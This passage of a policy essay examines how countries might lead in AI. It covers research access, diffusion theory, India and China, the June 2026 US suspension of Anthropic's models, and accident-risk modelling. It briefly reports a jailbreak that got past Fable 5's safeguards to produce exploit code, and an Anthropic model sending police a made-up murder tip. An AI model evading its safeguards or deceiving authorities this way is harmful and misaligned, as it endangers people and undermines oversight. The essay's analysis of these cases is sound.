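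This advantage may be brief. Once a company sells a model, researchers in any country can use it unless the company or its government refuses to supply that country. Physical Superintelligence kept its proof secret until Anthropic's model was close to release, so its head start in using the model was short. OpenAI could keep its strongest systems in-house for longer.

People also did work that the models did badly. Outside mathematicians checked the unit-distance proof and wrote a paper explaining it. They recognized very similar ideas in earlier papers that the AI had not credited, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. One of OpenAI's ten summer results solved a problem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on as a student (Aaronson 2026). In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the interesting ideas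 are hard to find in the write-up and that a computer-checked proof gives him no understanding. A country without specialists like him could have access to correct theorems but struggle to use them.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. Matt Pines, the head of Physical Superintelligence, points out that physics is different. In AI research, a new training method usually has to work on large computers before anyone can trust it. A lack of computing power is therefore probably a bigger obstacle in AI research than in pure mathematics, and a university with access to a leading model could have more promising ideas than it has the computing power to test.

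All this may mean that public research matters less. If a company's model can answer in days a question that might take a doctoral student years, a grant for the student is an expensive way to get the answer. The company's home country may benefit first without paying for the research. If the models also get better at improving AI, most progress in AI could happen inside the companies. The government could then save its money for sciences that need laboratories and for questions that no company wants to study.

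The opposite reading is that public access to computing and models matters more. A tool that greatly increases what a researcher can do leaves everyone without it further behind, and at present a few companies decide who gets it first. They also decide which problems to work on. OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that others had solved two equally famous problems, and it presents the result as evidence of how quickly its systems are improving. Companies with such motives can fund work on celebrated theorems, but they are less likely to fund years of work on why models deceive people. Axios also notes that a company selling research tools to scientists can compete with them using far greater resources. Scientists who fear this may avoid using the best tools on their best unpublished ideas.

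For now the second reading is more convincing, as long as public access doesn't mean building a public rival to the companies' models. NAIRR's budget is far too small for that, but public money could pay for time on existing models and for training people to use them well. NSF and the military research agency DARPA are trying something similar with AI Forge, which aims to bring together university researchers and the computing power, models and expertise needed for frontier research. The programme is limited to national-security problems, and the companies would have to agree to take part.

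The case for training people would weaken if models learned to choose good problems and explain their answers clearly. A country's research capacity would then depend mainly on computing power and access to the models.

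## Can a country lead by applying what others invent?

If foreign companies sell access to good models, a country could leave invention to them and concentrate on applying the models. The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known historical argument that countries rise by using new technology widely, whoever invented it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) has drawn attention from Microsoft and former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

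### Ding's theory

Many scholars explain the rise of great powers by "leading sectors", which are new and fast-growing industries. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers came to dominate through a near-monopoly on innovation in these industries. On this theory, Britain rose because of cotton, and Japan should have overtaken the United States because of its electronics.

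Ding thinks one industry is usually too small to explain so much. If an industry that makes up 4% of the economy doubles its output without using more workers or machines, the whole economy produces about 4% more. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity by 15% in industries making up 80% of the economy adds 12%, even though no single industry improves dramatically.

The larger gain takes much longer to arrive, because every industry has to change how it works. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, an interview with the European think tank ECIPE, Ding gives the example of American factories switching to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines, and only later gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit.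 Electricity took about four decades to raise productivity across the economy.

In Ding's theory, how fast a country gets through this process depends on how many competent engineers it has, because a few brilliant inventors can't redesign thousands of factories. Universities and other schools have to train many people to a decent standard, and they need close links with firms so that the people who apply a technology can learn from those who develop it. Ding also cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new technology now reaches the leading firms of other countries sooner than it used to, but that the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies has widened. If so, ideas cross borders fairly easily but are slow to spread beyond the leading firms, which makes it more valuable for a country to be good at spreading them at home.

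Higher productivity makes a country richer than its rivals, and military and political power follow later. Ding therefore treats leadership as gaining more than rivals do from using technology.

### Britain, America and Japan

The leading-sector account of Britain's industrial revolution begins with the spinning jenny and the water frame, which made cotton production surge. But textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income per head, as Wellisz (2024) notes in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book. Most of that growth came from mechanization in many industries. Ding treats iron machinery as the general-purpose technology and asks why it spread faster in Britain than in France or the Netherlands. He gives more weight to Britain's many mechanics and engineers, who could learn applied mechanics at evening lectures and in mechanics' institutes,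 than to the usual explanation, coal. The Dutch, he finds, already had cheap coal when iron machinery took off.

His second case runs from 1870 to 1913. Germany dominated chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time, and exported synthetic dyes around the world. Ambitious American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates. But MIT and other American schools turned chemistry into chemical engineering, a set of general methods that also worked in oil refining and food preservation. Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American industry in a similar way. The United States overtook Britain in productivity, which Germany never did.

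In the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to take over economic leadership. Instead its economy stagnated in the 1990s. Computers spread more widely in the United States, especially in services, and helped produce a productivity boom. Ding also statistically compares a larger group of countries to test whether those with better software engineering training adopted computers more widely.

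The Japanese case is open to other explanations. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist David Kang argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and was unwilling to make the reforms it needed. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's income per head reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These figures can't both use the same exchange rate. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American income per head would give it only about 43% of American output. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen, and Kang's point about size is better than Ding allows. His point about reform fits Ding's theory, since a country that avoids reform may also be slow to reorganize its offices around computers.

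The cases are also uneven evidence on whether a country can lead without inventing. British inventors developed the spinning machines and James Watt's steam engine, and Americans invented the transistor and the microprocessor. In both cases the country that used the technology most widely was also one of its leading inventors. These cases count against the idea that a single industry made a country rich, but they can't show that a country can lead by applying what others invent. The American chemical industry is the best evidence for that, though even there the Americans had sent their best students abroad to learn the science, which gave them the absorptive capacity to use it.

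### What the theory requires

Ding claims that the leading country was not always the main inventor but always spread the technology best, and that it needed widespread technical education to do so. He does not claim that a country can import technology and wait for it to spread. An applications-first policy that closed engineering departments to pay for software licences would go against his advice.

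He thinks the United States is better placed than China to adopt AI widely. By his count, 159 American universities meet a low standard for training ordinary AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. The United States also publishes more AI papers co-written by people at universities and companies. But the number of universities doesn't show how many engineers each trains, and Chinese universities have been adding AI courses quickly.

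Reviewers in Drezner and colleagues' roundtable find the theory hard to use in advance. Drezner objects that nobody can be sure which new technology will turn out to be general-purpose, and that politicians rarely plan for gains that are decades away. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know exactly which kinds of schools and training work. Without that, one can always conclude that a country that succeeded must have had good training. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify the kind, because it changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. He argues that the purpose was always to give many people the engineering knowledge that a new technology requires.

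The long delay may also not apply to AI. Ding dates the technology from 2012, when Hinton's students won the image contest, and doesn't expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030 even in the country that adopts it fastest. The quick spread of chatbots is consistent with his forecast, because employees can try them without their company reorganizing. But a system that can do a day's work by itself may need less reorganization than an electric motor did. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. If it did, a large supply of engineers would matter less and access to the best systems more.

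### Huang Ping's advice to China

Huang Ping, a public policy scholar in Shenzhen, thinks China is better at improving inventions than at originating them. In the September 2025 essay that Sinification translated, he advises the government not to overinvest in basic research. He argues that China only needs to avoid losing the AI contest, which the United States wants to win, so it should keep up in the most urgent technologies and put most of its effort into applications.

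Huang argues that foreign governments can block access to technologies such as advanced chips, but not to basic science. He also thinks that fear of such blockades has led to waste, because researchers now label applied projects as basic research to get funding, then produce papers that industry doesn't use.

Huang wants the state to act mainly as a customer. Public hospitals, schools and transport services, along with state-owned energy and aviation companies, would buy AI products before they are fully mature. The developers would get income and feedback, while the market would choose the technologies and business models. Local governments would be free to experiment, as Shenzhen did when it supported the carmaker BYD. Huang also opposes complete technological self-sufficiency, because China needs foreign markets if its strength is in commercial products.

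The plan to use the state as a customer fits Ding's theory well, because it would bring AI into many industries at once. The claim about basic science has weakened, because American companies now publish less. A country that waits for others to publish may need its own researchers to rediscover some of the methods.

Huang also gives a cultural reason for his advice, that Chinese tradition values useful knowledge more than knowledge for its own sake. This is a poor basis for a research budget, because nineteenth-century America was also better at applying science than at producing it, and it later led the world in science. China's leaders don't seem to accept the advice in full, since they plan to raise the share of research money that goes to basic research while also promoting the use of AI through AI Plus.

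### Should India leave the big models to others?

Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys, proposed a similar division of labour for India in 2024. He wants the big Silicon Valley companies to spend the billions that large language models cost. Indians would use those models to produce synthetic data (artificial training examples) and would train small language models for particular tasks. India could then become "the use case capital of AI globally" (quoted in Narayanan, 2025, *DeepSeek Shows Why Nandan Nilekani Is Right*).

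Narayanan supports the proposal with India's record. The government decided in 1976 to set up a chip company, but Indian chipmaking never took off. A home-grown operating system and Indian copies of TikTok failed too. The software services industry, by contrast, had $205 billion in exports in 2024 and employed about 5.4 million people. Private institutes such as NIIT and Aptech had trained thousands of programmers by the time foreign companies needed them to fix the Y2K date problem before 2000.

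This resembles Ding's mechanism, because many people of ordinary ability learned to use a technology that others had invented. But the industry grew by selling skills to foreign companies. It brought India income and jobs without making it a leader in computing, and export revenue doesn't show how widely Indian farms, shops and factories used computers.

India has less money for research than the countries it would compete with. It spends 0.6% of national output on research and development, compared with 2.4% in China (Palit and Kaur, *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, 2026). It already has the second-largest national community of software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. But many of its best researchers emigrate, and employers complain that engineering graduates need a lot more training. India therefore has part of what Ding's theory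 requires, though the quality of its engineers is less certain than their number.

Pankaj Saran, who heads the Indian think tank NatStrat, thinks India needs to do more than lead in applying AI. In Founding Fuel's *India's AI Moment* (2026), he points out that the United States and China are turning AI towards scientific discovery and national security. He wants India to do the same, and to consider security assessments of advanced AI, whether domestic or imported. He sees India's work on space, atomic energy and vaccines as evidence that the country can do advanced science on a limited budget.

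Palit and Kaur also argue that foreign companies and governments could control which models Indians may use, what the models can do and what they cost. Foreign models are trained mainly on English text, which makes them less useful in a country with more than twenty official languages. Nilekani's own plan depends on foreign suppliers, because it needs their large models to produce the synthetic data.

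India can address its language problem without building a model from nothing. Singapore's Sea-Lion project trains existing models further, which costs much less, and its model now handles 13 languages, including Tamil, Thai and Javanese. Palit and Kaur recommend something similar for India, with public and private money, open-source software and gradual steps towards its own models. The IndiaAI Mission already pays for both models and applications, so the practical dispute is about how to divide the money between them.

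### Starting from existing industries

Many governments want a complete national AI "stack", with their own chips, data centres and models. Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, advise them to start with the industries they already have. Norway could use robots and sensors to make offshore energy production safer. Bangladesh could use computer vision to check the quality of garments and then move into technical fabrics, which need some of the same skills. Kerry and Mishra recommend choosing two or three priority sectors, using public procurement to bring AI into them, and allowing five to ten years for a country to branch out into related industries. They would still have governments pay for chips or computing power where a shortage holds a sector back.

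They base this on data about private investment in AI companies from 2014 to 2025. Countries tend to specialize in AI that suits their economies, such as robotics in Japan and financial technology in India. Their earlier research also found that countries rarely jump into unrelated industries. These findings make the strategy realistic, but they don't show that it brings economic gains, because investment reflects what people expected to succeed. Most of the country examples describe what a country could do, and the essay gives no measured productivity gains for them.

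The advice also only partly fits Ding's theory. Ding expects the biggest gains when a technology reaches most of the economy, and a government that concentrates on two or three sectors could neglect the rest. Starting with a few sectors may still be sensible for a small country with few engineers.

### Does China adopt AI faster?

People who want the United States to pay more attention to applications often point to China as the country that already does this well. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys and finds they contradict each other.

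| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The first survey puts China in the lead, though it also found American organizations slightly ahead in fully implementing the technology. The Microsoft figures imply that China has more working-age users, about 150 million against 58 million in the United States, although the United States has the higher rate of use. The number of users matters to a company that wants customers or data, but the rate better shows how far a technology has spread through an economy.

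CSIS reads the McKinsey survey as showing that regular use of AI at work is more common in China (25%) than in North America (15%). But a further 31% in China and 42% in North America use AI both at work and privately. Adding the two groups gives exactly the totals of 56% and 57%, so the 25% and 15% are probably people who use AI only at work. If so, the survey shows no Chinese lead in AI use at work, and more private use in North America.

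China's clearest advantage is in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States. But China also has many more factory workers, and a robot that repeats a fixed movement may not use AI. The United States has the advantage in cloud computing, which makes it easier for a company to add AI to its existing software. Some American adoption depends on Chinese development. CSIS mentions American companies that use Chinese models, such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

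None of these figures measures whether AI made anyone more productive. Ding warns that some announcements of adoption are publicity, such as a Chinese hospital saying it has integrated DeepSeek. The surveys date from 2024 and 2025, and AI is spreading so quickly that they may be out of date. They are not good evidence that China adopts AI faster overall, so it is too early to cite China as proof that an applications-first policy works.

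### Are models becoming interchangeable?

A country that puts applications first is in a strong position if models become a commodity, meaning that buyers can switch between suppliers and choose by price. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Narayanan expected parts of the AI industry to become commoditized.

He was largely right about ordinary work. A hospital that needs summaries of consultations can choose among many models, and it gains little from one that can also prove theorems. Even in cybersecurity, older models can do some of the same work as the newest. In June 2026 Anthropic tested other models on software flaws that its new Fable 5 had identified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result because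 it was trying to persuade the government that Fable 5 posed no unusual danger.

Substitutes are harder to find for the most difficult work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The gap between American and Chinese models is also much larger on tests of long and difficult tasks than in everyday chat. A few users can therefore have no substitute for a model that most others could replace.

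Whether this lag matters for leadership depends on how fast users can change. A company that needs ten years to reorganize its work loses little if its models are always seven months behind the best. But the same lag can determine whether a laboratory is first to publish a proof, or whether a security team repairs a flaw before attackers find it.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

Unlike the technologies in Ding's historical examples, AI can often be withdrawn from the countries that use it. Germany couldn't stop an American factory from using a German chemical process once the factory had learned it. But many AI users send their requests to a supplier's computers, and the supplier or its government can stop the service at any time. Wei and Solingen raised the problem of depending on foreign platforms in 2025, and Palit and Kaur warned in March 2026 that this dependence could hurt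 India in a geopolitical crisis. Three months later, the United States government showed how quickly access could end.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, for general use. It released Mythos 5 the same day, but only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

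On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

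The order didn't cover American citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for all customers. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products had to find and replace every call to it in their software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

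The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The permission covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after almost three weeks offline. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing wider access to Mythos 5 with the government, including for its foreign partners in Project Glasswing.

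Anthropic made concessions in return. It added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. It promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and let the government test future models before release. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

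### What the shutdown means for other countries

The episode doesn't show that the United States used AI to pressure another country. The government said it feared misuse by hostile actors, and the shutdown affected American users too. The interruption was short, and customers could use older models. There is no public estimate of what it cost them.

Still, the order applied to citizens of allied and rival countries alike, and it took effect at once. When the government restored access to Mythos 5, American organizations got it first. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and called for more European independence in AI. That reaction is bad for the United States too, because foreign customers may prefer a weaker model if they can rely on it.

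The legal basis of the restrictions is unsettled. Reddie explains that export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border. In this case, the model stayed on computers in the United States, and foreign users sent requests to it. If the courts or Congress decided that this isn't an export, the government would need another law to impose such restrictions again. Foreign users can't count on such a decision, and a company may comply with an order long before a court rules, as Anthropic did.

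Building a national model would be expensive and would only partly reduce the risk. India would still need imported chips to train it, and the United States also controls chip exports. But chips already installed in an Indian data centre would normally keep working after a new export ban, whereas a rented model can stop working within hours.

### Do open-weight models solve the problem?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded. The United Arab Emirates publishes a series of such models, called Falcon, some of which run on ordinary consumer devices. A tested open-weight model is a good backup for routine uses. A ministry could rent the best model in normal times and switch to its own open-weight copy if the supplier cut off access.

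Open-weight models provide only limited insurance. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models, so a country that relies on them may only exchange one foreign supplier for another. If the developer keeps its next model private, the country's copy falls further behind each year. Running a large model for a whole government also requires many chips and engineers who can install, secure and adapt it. Under Ding's theory, a country should train such engineers anyway.

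Open weights are least likely to give a country access to the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's safeguards include separate programs that watch each request and block suspicious ones. These programs work because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls, but anyone who downloaded the model could leave them out. Publishing a model as capable as Mythos 5 would give defenders and attackers the same tool, which is a strong reason not to publish it.

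Older models are also the poorest substitute in cyber-defence. A clinic can write its notes with last year's model, but a bank that relies on one may face attackers using a newer model. A country that only applies AI can therefore protect most of its everyday uses at modest cost, but its access to the strongest defensive tools still depends on decisions made abroad.

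## How could neglecting extreme risks cost a country its lead?

A country's own AI systems can hurt it as much as a foreign supplier can. The fourth premise is that unmanaged extreme risks would destroy or block the gains from AI. An accident or attack could do enough damage to set the whole economy back. A frightened public could press the government to halt AI development. Even without a disaster, hospitals, banks and armed forces could avoid AI because they can't rely on it.

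The indirect losses from an AI catastrophe could be much larger than the direct damage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI systems, estimates that the direct damage might be about $100 billion. The loss could reach trillions if insurers then withdrew their cover, businesses lost interest in AI and investors moved their money elsewhere, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reported. AIUC profits when companies worry about such losses, and some people in the industry think its warnings are overblown.

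### Direct damage

In 2024 a faulty update from the American cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Although it didn't involve AI, the outage is one of the clearest examples of a single company's error spreading through the economy. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. More of the losses probably fell abroad than in the United States, so the error is unlikely to have weakened the country relative to its rivals.

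Jackson expects AI agents to cause accidents regularly. He draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. These accidents become serious when the parts are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. AI agents act very fast, and companies are adding them to systems that are already complex.

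A series of American outages in November 2026 may have been accidents of this kind. Sunnucks's *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware* reports that officials blamed a router installation for a four-hour halt to all flights on 13 November, and that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug when customers couldn't reach their accounts. The government and the companies denied that AI or an attack was responsible. But UNN's *Artificial intelligence may have indirectly triggered a series of large-scale IT outages* relays a report that bank and intelligence officials had privately told members of Congress that updates may have overloaded old systems as companies rushed to fix software flaws that AI had found. This explanation is unproven, but if it is true, AI contributed to the damage while working as intended.

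### Backlash and a halt

Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, warned Congress in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a major AI accident in the United States "could dissolve our lead", much as nuclear accidents had set back acceptance of nuclear power. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* makes the same comparison.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers argue that lasting progress requires risk management, because one highly visible incident could lead to harsh restrictions even if it did little harm. They share the Trump administration's aim of fast innovation and warn that badly aimed rules could also cost the United States its lead.

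They want the government to build three abilities:

- **Situational awareness:** officials should notice dangerous capabilities early. This would require $59.2 million a year for CAISI, legal protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails.
- **Policy agility:** agencies should be able to change rules quickly, with plans that they have prepared for particular emergencies.
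- **Incident response:** officials and companies should practise together and investigate afterwards what went wrong.

The reasoning is that a government may panic if it doesn't understand an incident well enough to choose a narrow response. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seven months later fits this concern. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress said that a functioning administration would simply have asked Anthropic for more tests or safeguards, according to Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism*. The researcher Gary Marcus, who had expected the United States and China to tie, thought the government had hindered its own side. But public outcry didn't cause the order, and the interruption was short.

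If a country is seven months ahead and stops development for a year while its rival continues at the same pace, it ends up five months behind. The rival might stop too, since a frightening accident in California could also alarm people in Beijing. However, Egan and colleagues think the Chinese Communist Party can more easily override domestic rules that block progress, because it faces no democratic checks. If they are right, the same accident might stop development in the United States but not in China.

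Governments have so far reacted to AI incidents more mildly than the argument implies. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up murder tip, and that the company had taken more than two months to tell the police. Days later, a White House task force ordered AI companies to report rogue agents immediately or face consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* ("Anthropic's AI made a false murder report"). The order didn't halt AI development. But a false tip is a poor guide to how the public would react to an accident that killed thousands of people.

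### Systems that users cannot rely on

Distrust could slow the use of AI even without an accident or ban, though people also use technology they distrust. Egan and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew survey in which twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. The Federation of American Scientists cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI. Generative AI spread quickly while these polls were being taken. In South Africa, businesses and public institutions continued to adopt AI tools even after the government withdrew its draft national AI policy because it contained invented academic references, according to allAfrica's *South Africa Delays AI Policy After Fake References Scandal*.

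Reliability matters more where a mistake could kill someone. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the most versatile forms of machine learning are not reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. It wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. TRT Haber cites a CNN report that an American military AI system produced a false nuclear report about weapons parts on a Chinese ship, and that aircraft took off before officials noticed the error. After such an error, commanders will probably use the system less or insist on checks that slow it down. CNAS (2026) notes that earlier failures of military software led to decades of investment in testing.

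Insurance may be a better sign of business confidence than polls, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. Several now want to avoid covering AI risks. New standard wording lets American insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported in October 2026 that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million. Specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

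Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. But it would struggle if a flaw in one widely used model led to thousands of claims at the same time. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that legal liabilities have already held back AI use at larger companies, though his company sells insurance against them. There is no good measurement of how much adoption this has prevented, or whether it has slowed the United States more than its rivals.

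A country could avoid the delay by accepting unreliable systems, but it would then have more accidents. Its net gain from adopting AI quickly would depend on how much harm those accidents did.

### Five races and one measure

Jackson's paper is an attempt to answer this. He describes AI competition as a pentathlon of five races, a list he takes from earlier work by Colin Kahl, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd:

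- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people
- using AI throughout the economy
- dominating the worldwide market for AI systems
- gaining military and intelligence power from AI
- avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large-scale disaster

Jackson thinks most strategies put too much emphasis on reaching AGI or some other milestone first. Whoever gets there first has only begun to receive benefits, which then accumulate over many years in what Ding has called a marathon. Jackson therefore judges a country by its accumulated net benefit, which is its gain from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption, including harm that other countries' AI causes it.

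He describes four possible futures. The benefits are large in all of them, and only the costs differ.

| Worldwide result | Typical accidents | Value of managing risk well |
|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | Mostly small and confined to one company | Slightly higher gains |
| Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent, and sometimes spreading between companies or countries | Can decide who gains most |
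| Small net cost | Frequent major disruption that spreads across industries or borders | Can turn a loss into a gain |
| Large net cost | Near-catastrophic damage, with countries repeatedly hit by others' accidents | May decide whether a company or state survives |

The countermeasures Jackson recommends mostly concern how people use AI, so they need not slow model development. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour. A power grid can keep a manual mode, and a data centre can prepare to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off the others. Companies may invest too little in such protection because an unprotected supplier or customer can still pass an accident on to them. Jackson suggests that companies work together on this or that governments take the lead.

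One analysis finds that prominent national plans discuss AI risks but don't treat skill in managing them as a source of national advantage. The American AI Action Plan comes closest because it aims to put the country at the forefront of testing frontier models for national-security risks, but its strategy for winning is mainly speed. China's 15th Five-Year Plan and AI Plus policy include risk monitoring or emergency response without presenting either as a competitive strength. The European Commission puts much more emphasis on safety, but not to outdo other powers. These findings concern only the text of the plans, and a country can become resilient without describing resilience as an advantage.

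### When does the late starter win?

Jackson argues that managing risk can decide the contest. He compares the winner of the sprint with a runner-up that starts later, gets the same yearly benefits and has 5% lower accident costs. In his two middle futures, the runner-up eventually accumulates more net benefit. He draws the curves without giving numbers.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not Jackson's. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. The leader loses 90 a year to accidents, which leaves 10. The follower loses 5% less, or 85.5, which leaves 14.5, but it starts five years later. After t years, the leader has accumulated 10t and the follower 14.5(t − 5), so the follower catches up after about 16 years.

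In general, if the yearly benefit is B, the leader's yearly accident cost is C, the follower saves a fraction a of that cost and the head start is d years, the follower overtakes after

t = d × (1 + (B − C) / (a × C))

The result changes enormously with the size of the accident costs.

| Leader's accident costs | Follower's accident costs | Leader's net benefit per year | Follower's net benefit per year | Follower overtakes after |
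|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 80 | 81 | 405 years |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 years |
| 90 | 85.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 16 years |
| 103 | 97.85 | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead from the start |

In the last row, the follower is ahead immediately because the leader loses 3 a year while the follower has lost nothing. That would change if the leader's accidents also hurt the follower, as Jackson acknowledges. If the follower loses 10 a year from those accidents during the five years before it has its own AI, it overtakes the leader only after about 12 years and needs 28 years to make up its own losses.

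A shorter head start helps the follower. With a delay of seven months, the average lag of Chinese models, the follower would need less than two years instead of 16, and 47 years instead of 405. Jackson also points out that the winner of the sprint may have large development debts that a follower avoids. These debts make little difference when accidents do little damage. If the leader had to repay 50, the follower in the first row would still need 355 years.

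The leader can also learn from the follower. Suppose that in the 90-cost case it copies the follower's methods after ten years and cuts its costs to 85.5. By then the leader has accumulated 100 and the follower 72.5. Both gain 14.5 a year from that point, so the follower never closes the gap. A following country's advantage in managing risk therefore has to be hard to copy, or at least last long enough for it to catch up.

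### Leads that compound

The example so far assumes that countries simply add up their yearly gains. In practice they can invest these gains in better computers, factories and research, which produce further gains. If both countries reinvest at a continuous yearly return r, the follower in the 90-cost case eventually catches up only if

1.45 × e^(−5r) > 1

The 1.45 is the follower's yearly net benefit divided by the leader's, and e^(−5r) is the disadvantage of starting to invest five years later. At a return of 3%, the follower needs about 20 years to catch up instead of 16. At 5% it needs 25, and at 7% it needs 43. Above about 7.4% it never catches up. When accidents cost only 20, the leader stays ahead permanently at any return above a quarter of a percent.

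Jackson's argument therefore works best when accident costs are close to the benefits and the early lead doesn't compound. There is little evidence that costs are that high today. He himself describes the damage so far as fairly modest and mostly confined to the people or organizations that caused it. If AI added 1% to America's yearly output of about $30 trillion, the gain would be $300 billion. Accidents would cost 90% of that only if an incident as expensive as CrowdStrike's happened roughly every week. Better data could change this assessment, since Oxford Economics, a consultancy, finds that existing databases of AI incidents depend on crowdsourcing and inconsistent standards. Future agents may also cause much more expensive accidents than today's agents do.

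Experts disagree about whether an AI lead would compound. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) criticizes an all-out race based on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives a reason to expect short leads. Better hardware, more efficient methods and the spread of knowledge make a capability cheaper to reproduce once one developer has demonstrated it. But if the leading models greatly speed up research on their successors, a rival could copy each one and still fall further behind, and a 5% saving on accidents would hardly matter.

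### A catastrophe that every country shares

Jackson deliberately leaves out human extinction and other global catastrophes, though he doesn't recommend ignoring them. His model suits frequent accidents of moderate size, which leave countries able to compete but harm some more than others. National rank is the wrong measure for a single catastrophe that devastated every country, because a government could not justify it by pointing out that its rivals had suffered slightly more.

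A country's caution also can't protect it from another country's failure. Suppose two countries each have an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If one country eliminates its own risk, its citizens still face the 2% from the other. Sytsma expects more actors to have an incentive to acquire a dangerous capability as its cost falls, so the danger from abroad could rise even while a cautious country's own systems become safer.

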